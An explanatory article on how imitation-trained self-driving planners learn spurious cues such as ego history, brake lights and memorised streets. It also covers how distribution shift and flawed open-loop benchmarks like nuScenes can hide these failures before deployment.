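# Spurious cues and distribution shift in learned driving models: finding and reducing both before deployment

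## Learned driving models and two ways a good test score can mislead

A learned driving model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that turns what a car's sensors record into a plan for where the car should go next. Engineers fit the model to recordings of people driving instead of writing its driving rules by hand. They then score it on other recordings or in a simulator before it controls a car on the road. A model can score well and still drive badly on the road, either because it relies on something that merely accompanied good driving in the recordings or because the roads it drives on differ from those in the test.

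### What a driving model takes in and puts out

Alpamayo 1.5, which the chip company NVIDIA released in March 2026, is a useful example because its inputs and outputs are public. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model's documentation page, lists four cameras as the standard setting, with four frames from each covering the last 0.4 seconds. The model also receives the car's last 16 positions and headings, sampled ten times a second, and text such as a navigation instruction. It outputs 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, that trace the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Because the points are timed, they also set the car's speed. The model also writes a short explanation of the manoeuvre. A model that takes in images and text and produces a driving plan is called a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists about 115,000 hours of training video for the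 larger successor, compared with 80,000 for version 1.5.

The planner is the model, or the part of it, that outputs the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Early driving networks output a steering command instead. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that later networks switched to paths because another program can check a path for collisions, road edges and comfort before the car follows it, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone.

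Engineers call the car that the model drives the "ego" vehicle. The ego history is the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, when the model takes them as input, and the ego status is only the current values.

### Training by imitation

The usual way to train a planner is behaviour cloning, in which the model π learns to predict the action a that an expert driver took in each recorded situation s. Training minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all recorded pairs, where ℓ measures how far the model's prediction is from the expert's action. For a planner, a is the path the human drove, and ℓ is often the displacement error, which is the distance in metres between that path and the planned one and is usually written as L2 in papers. If the model outputs probabilities, training instead raises the probability of the recorded action, as described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of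 AI for machines that act in the physical world.

That calculation doesn't account for the driver's reasons, so using any input that helps predict the action lowers the error, whether or not the driver was reacting to it. The recorded path is also only one of the acceptable options. Guan and colleagues point out that a driver turning across traffic may wait, creep forward or go, and the recording shows only what the driver did that time.

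### One network, or a planner among other parts

Companies traditionally built self-driving systems as a chain of separate programs. One found the objects around the car, another predicted their movements, and others planned a path and turned it into steering and braking. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single trained system in which every part serves the final plan. Guan and colleagues say the term is now used loosely, since many systems called end-to-end still build a map or a list of objects along the way.

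Waymo's driverless taxis use a design between these two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data, a vision-language model for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that uses both to generate paths. Training adjusts the whole system together, as in an end-to-end model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate layer on the car then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

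Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo competes with these companies, and Axios noted that the standards it is asking for suit a company with its head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the designs are more alike than the public debate suggests.

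When a planner works from a list of objects, a tester can give it a correct list to find out whether a failure in fog began with object detection or with planning. With a single network that goes from camera images to a plan, the tester can only change pixels and look at the resulting path. Waymo's checking layer guards against dangerous paths, but it checks only the path, not what led the network to produce it, so it might well let through a needless stop on an empty road.

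### Causal features, spurious cues and shortcuts

A causal feature is an input that affects what the expert driver does, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A spurious cue is correlated with the right action in the training data but does not cause it. A model that relies on a spurious cue has learned a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes moved, it fell to random guessing because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. No test score on that layout could have shown which of these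 rules the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that more data alone solves the problem, because very large datasets have systematic biases too.

A car that has been slowing for the past second is usually still slowing in the next, so a model can predict much of the recorded braking from the car's own recent motion, called ego history, without using the road. Removing ego history is not a simple fix, because some of it matters to good driving. Speed is also a causal feature, since a driver at 60 km/h brakes earlier than a driver at 30, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) notes that smooth driving often depends on past actions. The problem is what the model uses the input for. Researchers call it causal confusion when an imitating model treats a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as its cause, for instance by braking because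 the brake light on the dashboard is on.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers commonly score a model first on held-out data, which are recordings from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. This is normally an open-loop test. The model proposes a plan for each recorded scene and receives a score for it, but the recording continues unchanged. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next.

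NVIDIA reports results on both recorded and simulated driving for Alpamayo 1.5. On 937 difficult recorded samples, the best of six proposed paths was on average 1.11 metres from the human driver's. In 910 scenarios simulated in AlpaSim, the model scored 0.81. Neither figure can be inferred from the other, because a path that hits a cyclist may be much closer to the human's than a safe path is.

### When the road differs from the data

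A driving system's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which it has approval to drive. Engineers call this the operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) describes in terms of the conditions a system is specifically designed for. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle limited to a set area, daylight and speeds of up to 25 miles an hour. Recordings seldom cover even a narrow domain evenly, and the domain itself changes. Both can lead to distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the system meets in use.

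Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort shifts by which probability distribution changes. Let x be the input and y the right answer. In covariate shift, P(x) differs between training and use, while P(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. For example, a planner trained in clear weather may receive images washed out by fog. The right way to drive in fog has not changed, but the model has seen few or no examples of it. Such shifts vary in how much they reduce performance. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed one condition at a time for simulated driving models and found drops of about 31% from day to night and from country to town, but only about 7% for moderate rain.

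A prior-probability shift changes P(y), the frequency of each type of case y, but not what each type looks like. Suppose one recorded scene in 500 contains a work zone, and then a summer of road repairs raises that to one in 50. Any weakness at work zones now counts ten times as much in the car's average performance, even though no new kind of scene has appeared.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). If a city bans right turns on red, the correct response to the same view of an empty junction changes from turning to waiting. Training on more of the old recordings would make the model worse, because they show the old behavior. P(x) and P(y|x) can also change together, as when a company takes its cars to a country with different streets and different rules. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered that combination impossible to solve.

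These shifts all come from outside the car, but a model also causes a shift through its own driving. Expert drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre too far left. A small steering error puts the car in such a position, where the model is more likely to err again.

Spencer and colleagues use a 2011 result to show how a driving model's mistakes can add up. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited, over a drive of T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, so the worst case grows with T²ε. At ten decisions a second for a minute, T is 600. If ε is 0.001, Tε is 0.6 mistakes and T²ε is 360. Real planners may make far fewer mistakes than this worst case. If every situation the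 model gets into appears in the expert's recordings, even rarely, the bound grows only in proportion to T, which is why examples of recovery are so useful.

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding noise to the steering and acceleration of five planners in simulation. Under the strongest slowly varying noise, the score of Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, fell from 89.87 to 52.90 out of 100, and in one example it drifted from its lane into oncoming traffic. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in a simulator, fell only from 93.87 to 87.08. The noise stands in for a planner's own errors, but because the testers added it, the test doesn't measure how large those errors are.

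### How shortcuts and shifts connect

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on a test as long as the shortcut's correlation holds. Suppose a cue agrees with the right action in 99% of recorded scenes. A model that follows only that cue will also be right in about 99% of held-out scenes, because they come from the same collection. In a setting where the cue agrees only half the time, the same model will be wrong in half the scenes.

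A shifted test exposes a spurious cue only if the shift breaks the correlation the model relies on. Fog doesn't change the correlation between past slowing and present braking, so a fog test can miss that a planner is copying its own recent motion. Letting the model drive reveals more, because its ego history then contains its own mistakes instead of an expert's good decisions.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, draw a general rule from this: a shift disturbs how the expert's action relates to its correlates but not how it relates to its causes, so the most robust model relies on causes alone. (A new traffic rule is an exception, as it changes what the causes call for.) Spencer and colleagues object to the diagnosis. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, they argue, every relevant variable was open to the model, so unlimited data covering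 all situations would have removed the fault with no causal analysis. They see a covariate shift that the model's own driving brings about. The quarrel bears mostly on remedies, since both camps agree that a model can have low held-out error and still drive badly.

A model with no shortcut can also fail under a shift because its training data had no similar cases. Canevaro and colleagues ran the same five planners on 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, many of them crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. Diffusion Planner dropped from 89.87 to 37.49. The recorded human drivers scored 90.71, although the testers had loosened several thresholds and removed scenes in which the human drive failed the check. Diffusion Planner may have lost some of its score because it had memorised streets, which would be a shortcut. But PDM-Closed also fell, from 92.84 to 48.07, largely because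 it made little progress along its route, and its hand-written rules leave little room for a learned shortcut. A tester therefore cannot tell from a drop in a new city which fault to repair. The remedy for a missing case is to add examples of it, but a shortcut may persist through any number of new examples in which the cue still works.

Anyone who builds such a model, or judges whether it is ready, needs to know how imitation produces shortcuts before choosing a driving test that a model relying on shortcuts would fail. The next step is to probe the trained model by intervention, which means changing one input or object while keeping everything else fixed, to see whether the plan changes. If the model writes out its reasons, the tester must also find out whether those reasons determine how it drives. Retraining comes next, followed by trials in unfamiliar places and conditions. Much of this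 work happens in simulation, so the simulator must also be checked against real driving before anyone decides whether and where to release the model. After release, the operator can compare the tests with what happens to the fleet, including any recalls.

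## How an imitating model learns to follow the wrong cue

de Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion with an imagined pair of driving networks. Both have the same design and learn from the same recordings, but network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well. On the road, B drives well and A doesn't. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver presses the brake, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out in front of A, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so A doesn't brake and the light stays off.

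A had more information than B and drove worse, which de Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### Why repeating the last action scores so well

Suppose a driving log has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five separate times for 20 frames each. A rule that repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame is wrong only on the frames where the driver starts or stops braking. There are ten of these, so the rule scores 99%. A rule that never brakes scores 90%. A network that predicts braking from the view of the road but gets one frame in 50 wrong scores 98%, which is lower than the score of the first rule, which doesn't use the road at all.

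The copying rule does well on the log because the log always contains the driver's last action, so the rule brakes one frame after the driver does. When the rule controls the car, the last action is its own. If the car sets off without braking, the last action is always "no brake", and the car never brakes. If it completed the same route, it would miss all 100 frames of braking.

The shortcut scores even higher when frames are recorded more often. At twice the frame rate, the same drive fills 2,000 frames and the rule still makes ten errors, so its score rises to 99.5%. All of its errors come when the driver's action changes, and an average over frames gives those moments almost no weight.

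### The causal graph behind the brake light

de Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Let X be what the model sees in the current frame, split into factors such as the pedestrian and the dashboard light, and let A be the driver's current action. Let Z stand for the previous frame, meaning what was visible then and what the driver did. Arrows run from Z to the factors in X: the pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is still there, and the brake that the driver pressed a moment ago has turned on the light. Only the factors that the driver reacts to have an arrow to A. The pedestrian has one and the light has none. The light and the current braking still go together, because both descend from Z. Statisticians call Z a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without either affecting the other.

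Ordinary training estimates P(A | X), the probability of an action among the recorded frames with a given input. Driving requires P(A | do(X)), the probability of the action if someone set the input to that value, which would remove Z's influence on X.

The log of 1,000 frames shows how much these probabilities can differ. Suppose the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The light is on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 95 of them, so P(brake | light on) is 95%. The light is off in the other 900 frames, and the driver is braking in five of them, so P(brake | light off) is about 0.6%. If a mechanic rewires the light to come on at random, the driver ignores it and still brakes in 10% of frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) and P(brake | do(light off)) are both 10%.

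Letting the model drive has a similar effect to the rewiring, because the light then depends on the model's actions. de Haan and colleagues treat any change in the inputs between recording and use as this kind of intervention. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get P(A | do(X)) right only if it has the right causal graph. Behaviour cloning doesn't train the model to find that graph, because its loss depends only on P(A | X).

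### Experiments with and without the extra input

To test whether an extra input does this damage, de Haan and colleagues added one in MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, including Pong. The experts were programs that had learned by trial and error. For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave some of them the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The others got random noise in place of the number, or the unmarked screen.

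All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they played the games, the comparison networks approached the expert's score as they were given more demonstrations. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do the same, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action as a digit in the corner of the screen had lower held-out error than the comparison network but played worse. Adding one misleading cue is therefore enough to cause the failure, though such a digit is a cleaner cue than most in a driving log.

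Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, found the same pattern in driving while comparing ways to show a network its surroundings. Their networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using a front camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also showed the car's past positions. The expert they imitated was the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The researchers measured how well each network predicted held-out actions, then let it drive ten times at each of eight new locations, for ten minutes of game time. If the car stopped moving for 30 seconds, the game's driver intervened.

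| Overhead plan | Past positions shown | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. A value of 0.834 means the network typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, and 0.989 means about 37%. In both layouts, the network with history predicted better but drove about half as far between interventions. Collision rates varied widely from run to run (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), so the agreement between the layouts is stronger evidence than any one figure. The training data even included some recoveries,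 because the researchers disturbed the expert's controls every 30 seconds.

de Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed overfitting to the expert's situations, and another of their results suggests some caution. Adding a road map, which holds no record of past actions, also shortened the distance, to 218.94 and 213.79. Some of the harm may come from extra inputs in general.

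### Cars that stop and never start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that a driving network can learn a shortcut based only on the car's current speed. They trained networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a single camera image, the speed and a turn instruction. A car standing at a red light is almost always still standing in the next frame, so the recordings link low speed to no acceleration. A network that learns this link stops too much and has trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem.

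An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of episodes lost to inertia rose as training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, the model trained on only 10 hours drove best. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety, since the extra hours mostly repeated common situations. A company that responds to stalled cars by collecting more ordinary driving data may make them stall more often.

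Chance also affects how a network fails. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop where there was no threat and ran out of time. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which a car that applies more throttle stalls less often but crashes more often. A developer who reports only the stall rate could therefore improve it by making the car more dangerous.

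### Copying an action that isn't among the inputs

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that one cue, the expert's previous action, explains many reported cases. They call reliance on this cue the copycat problem. In their example, a car waits at a red light that then turns green. A model that repeats the previous action is right on every recorded frame except the one in which the driver starts moving. When the model controls the car on the road, it stays stopped after the light turns green.

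An imitating model is likely to learn to repeat the expert's last action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can work out that last action from its inputs. Two successive camera frames can be enough to reveal the action, because they show how the car has just moved.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying by training a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In six simulated robot tasks, they compared each expert with an imitator that saw two successive observations. The imitator was easier to predict in every task. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator, and for a humanoid robot it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some imitators of a running robot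 never started to move. They also point out that a longer history makes held-out demonstrations more likely under the model while performance falls, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made the held-out score worse.

In a more extreme case, Lee (2026, *Aero-VPA*) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by cloning an expert on about 5.5 million frames. The median error in the commanded velocity was 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, yet the drone failed all 60 of its missions. Its inputs included the last command, which on expert flights was within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one. Swapping in the last command from a different frame changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. A version trained without the last command copied the measured velocity instead, so removing the most obvious input doesn't rule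 out copying.

A short history doesn't always do this much harm. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on quarter-second histories of camera, laser and speed data, without past controls. Kieto reports that the network drove for hours without a collision. However, its car was alone on the road, and only 2.0% of the training windows contained braking, so the runs hardly tested whether it would brake for anything.

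History can do harm in ways other than copying. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that each added input spreads the training examples more thinly, so the car can more easily reach a combination of inputs it has seldom seen. *MOON* (2026) covers navigation models that follow written directions and tend to carry on after a wrong turn. When the researchers replaced the models' visual history with copies of the current image or with noise, most of the harm from that history remained. Copying can't explain the remaining harm, since the replacements contain no past actions.

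### How small errors can grow over a drive

A copycat's errors come at the worst moments, but even errors at random moments can lead to more errors later in the drive. The previous section's worst case of T²ε mistakes comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which treats ε as an average over the drive and assumes that each of the T steps has a penalty between 0 and 1.

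Until the model first departs from the expert's actions, it is in the expert's situations and has the expert's costs. After that, the recordings place no limit on how badly it drives, so the argument allows the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. If εₜ is the chance of a departure at step t, the expected extra cost is at most the sum of εₜ × T over all steps. The εₜ add up to Tε, which gives

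J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected cost of the whole drive.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which each prediction uses the previous prediction as its input. After one slip, every answer is wrong until another slip happens to put it right. The expected number of mistakes is

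T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

For the same 600 steps and ε of 0.001 as before, that is about 126 mistakes, well short of the worst case of 360.

The growth is slower if the car can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A slight drift within the lane has a small u, and hitting a kerb has a large one. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, but here ε has to be the model's error in the situations that the model itself reaches. Held-out data can't provide that figure because it contains only the expert's situations. (Their training method, DAgger, has the expert label the model's own situations.)

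More optimistically, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that error can grow only linearly with the length of the drive, even when a model learns from recordings alone. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy for the whole drive that can represent the expert exactly, and training that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions. They accept that imitation is often unstable in practice and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

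Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, respond that such results require matching the expert's actions in a sense that isn't achievable when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. They construct systems in which small disturbances die out by themselves, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Expert data with enough spread avoids this exponential growth. In their simulations, carrying out several predicted actions before taking a new observation also helped. A planner that outputs a path several seconds long may lose some of that benefit if it replans many times a second.

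Each of Kieto's recordings began up to 0.25 metres to the side and up to 3 degrees off heading. This small variation may have helped the network recover from the large deviations that Kieto observed.

All of these results use average error, which is a poor measure of a copycat model because its few errors all occur when the car needs to do something new.

### Cues from the scene

Masking the dashboard and removing the history would still leave cues in the scene. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for these cues in a planner called VAD. Pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so the network may use the pushchair to recognise the pedestrian. The same can happen with traffic lights and crossings. If other cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down for the junction itself. It would then slow at empty junctions and react late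 to a car braking on the open road.

Tang and colleagues derived these suspected cues from a causal diagram of the planner, not from observed failures. Codevilla and colleagues observed one scene cue in CARLA, where their networks reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in training.

Location can also be a cue. If every recording of a stop sign behind a tree comes from the same corner, the shopfront on that corner predicts the stop as well as the sign does. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) counts weather, road geometry, traffic density and biases in data collection as context that affects both what the system perceives and what the driver does. Data collection can also add cues that don't exist on real roads. For example, the simulator drew green marker points along the route, and they appeared in Kieto's training images.

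Suppose it rains in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and the driver slows down in 60% of the rainy scenes and 10% of the dry ones. The wipers are visible in the camera image, and they are running in 95% of the rainy scenes and 5% of the dry ones. The driver slows down in 118 of the 230 scenes with the wipers running, or 51%, but in only about 11% of the scenes with them off, so running wipers look like a strong reason to slow down.

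To estimate what the wipers themselves do, take the driver's behaviour with the wipers running, separately for rain and dry weather, and weight each by how common that weather is overall:

P(slow | do(wipers on)) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20%.

The same sum with the wipers off also gives 20%, so the wipers have no effect. This calculation is called backdoor adjustment, and Tang and colleagues base their training method on an approximation of it.

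### Why the recordings alone may not settle it

The adjustment depends on the 40 dry scenes in which the wipers were running. If the driver had used the wipers in every rainy scene and at no other time, there would be no data on what the driver does in such scenes. A model that slows for rain and a model that slows for wipers would then behave identically in every recorded scene, however many there were. Telling them apart would require a scene with rain or running wipers but not both. The unlimited data that Spencer and colleagues have in mind would include such scenes.

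Statistical tests for causes have a similar problem with history. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The two true causes of the expert's action scored 0.377 and 0.707, and the planted previous action scored 0.654, so the raw scores didn't distinguish it from them. The usual next step is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. The scores then fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the planted cue, so the test would have found no causes. The past already determines the current state in MountainCar, so even a true cause adds almost nothing.

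Samsami and colleagues are more optimistic about finding causes in logs. Their method uses Granger causality, in which an input counts as a cause of speed if its past values improve predictions of future speed made from all the other recorded data. The method selected two of 128 factors, and the resulting model stalled and crashed less than earlier models in CARLA. They acknowledge, however, that the test identifies true causes only when the data includes everything that may influence speed. If the logs didn't include the brake pedal, the dashboard light could pass the test, because it comes on before the car has slowed.

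Real recordings leave out some of what influences the expert's actions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knew but the log lacks from disturbances that neither the expert nor the log captured. A siren that the driver heard would be an example of the first, and a gust of wind that affected both the car and the recorded steering would be an example of the second. They note that it is impossible in general to recover the expert's policy from such data without further assumptions.

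Their method assumes that the disturbance adds to the action and stops having an effect after a known number of steps. It also uses history to infer what the expert knew, for example that there was a siren because the driver had begun to pull over. Removing all history to prevent copying makes this kind of inference impossible.

### Listing suspect cues before training

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving, because methods that separate causal factors struggle in complex scenes. Before training starts, a builder can at least work out which cues to distrust, using the following procedure, which draws on the failures above.

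1. List everything the network will receive, and look at the processed images as well as the list of sensors. The dashboard, reflections in the windscreen, timestamps and leftover marker points all count as inputs.

2. For each item, ask what the driver would do if that item alone changed. A pedestrian in a different place would change the driver's action, while a faulty brake light would not. Current speed needs a note of its own, because drivers do react to it and it also carries a trace of the last action. Anything unclear stays on the list of suspects.

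3. Score the rules "repeat the last action" and "never brake" on the recordings, then score them again using only the frames around a change of action. If the copying rule gets 99% overall, a network's 99% means very little. Next, train a small network to recover the last action from each group of inputs. Any group that allows this can support copying, even if the last action itself isn't an input.

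4. Tabulate the driver's actions against place, weather, time of day, road type, traffic density and the types of vehicle nearby. Count the scenes in which a cue appears without its usual cause, and those in which the cause appears without the cue. If either count is zero, more recordings of the same kind won't help. The builder needs to record or simulate the missing scenes.

5. Ask the drivers what they reacted to that the car didn't record, such as a siren, a wave from another driver or a passenger's request. The model may explain those actions by whatever else was in view.

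6. For each suspect, write down the mistake that a model relying on it would make, in a form that someone can test. For speed, the car would stay put after the light turns green. For junctions, it would slow down at an empty one. Rank the suspects by how well they predict the driver's action and how much harm the mistake could do, and start collecting the missing scenes for those at the top. Some need no new data: for the dashboard light, masking the dashboard is enough.

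## Choosing a driving test that a shortcut cannot pass

The easiest way to check a driving test is to train a model without camera input and score it on the test. The model receives everything else the planner receives, such as speed, acceleration, past positions and the turn instruction. If it scores about as well as the planner, the planner could have reached its score without using the view of the road.

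### Scoring a model without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran this check on the standard planning test of the time in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. nuScenes is a public collection of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Researchers usually score plans on it by displacement error, averaged over the planned points for the next three seconds.

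The camera-free network took in 21 numbers: four recent positions and headings, the current velocity and acceleration, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. It trained for six passes through the data on a single graphics processor. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the check without the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They scored every model, including UniAD, another camera-based planner, with the same code and also counted the plans that ran into the kerb.

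| Model | Cameras | Ego status | Average displacement error | Collisions with road users and objects | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

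Without ego status, both camera planners had larger displacement errors than a rule that keeps going straight. But they hit the kerb much less often than that rule, so they must have been getting useful information from the cameras. Displacement error hardly reflects this, because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data.

A camera-free model can show that a planner could ignore its cameras, but not whether it does, so Li and colleagues also gave the trained VAD blank images. Its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect anything.

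The collision rates were too coarse to show which model was better. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gap between their network's 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% came from two or three of 4,819 samples. The usual code also divided the road into half-metre squares, so it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

The turn instruction also inflated scores. By convention, it was set to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds, so it revealed part of the path the network had to predict. Adding it cut the camera-free network's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. Anyone running this check should give the camera-free model the same instruction the planner receives and find out how the test produces it.

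Later benchmarks dealt with several of these faults. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses 120 hours of recorded driving and scores plans out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The researchers removed scenes in which a car holding its speed and heading would have scored above 80, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. This filtering lowered the constant-speed car's average from 79 to 22 and raised the human's from 91 to 95. The researchers also took the turn instruction from the lane map instead of the driver's future path.

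The constant-speed car was bound to do badly because the researchers had used it to choose the scenes. A network trained only on ego status and the turn instruction is a fairer comparison. It scored 65.6 on the 12,000 test scenes, while four sensor-based planners scored between 83.4 and 84.0 and the human drivers scored 94.8. Sensors clearly help on this test, but the network without them still got more than three quarters of the planners' score.

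*DriveE2E* (2025) suggests that the easy scenes in nuScenes were as much of a problem as the displacement error measure. On its more varied recordings, the camera-free model had the largest displacement error and drove worst in simulation. Researchers have continued to use nuScenes, however. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reliance on ego status in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, but still chose nuScenes displacement error as a main measure, with newer benchmarks as supplements.

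The first version of NAVSIM now leaves little room to separate the best planners. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a camera-only planner that scores 94.6 on it, almost level with the human drivers.

### Test roads that the model has already seen

Comparing a planner with a camera-free model can't show whether the planner uses its cameras to recognise the street. If the test drives pass through the same junctions as the training drives, a network can use memorised lane layouts instead of inferring them from the image.

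*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja and colleagues, 2023) measured this in online mapping, the task of drawing the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its sensors. UniAD and VAD both learn this task as a step towards planning. In nuScenes, about 79% of validation frames and 86% of test frames lay within five metres of a training frame. In Argoverse 2, a larger collection from six American cities, the shares were 45% and 42%.

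The researchers divided both collections again so that training and test frames came from different streets, then retrained the models. The accuracy of MapTRv2, the best camera-only model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. One network trained on the original division had drawn a side road that wasn't visible in any of its images.

The leak would also have led a team that trusted the original test to add denser data that did little to help the model map new streets. Using four times as many frames from the nuScenes training drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by no more than 0.7 on the new one. But the models ranked in largely the same order on both divisions, so published rankings may be more reliable than published scores. These results are for mapping, and the drop in score for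 a complete planner could be smaller or larger.

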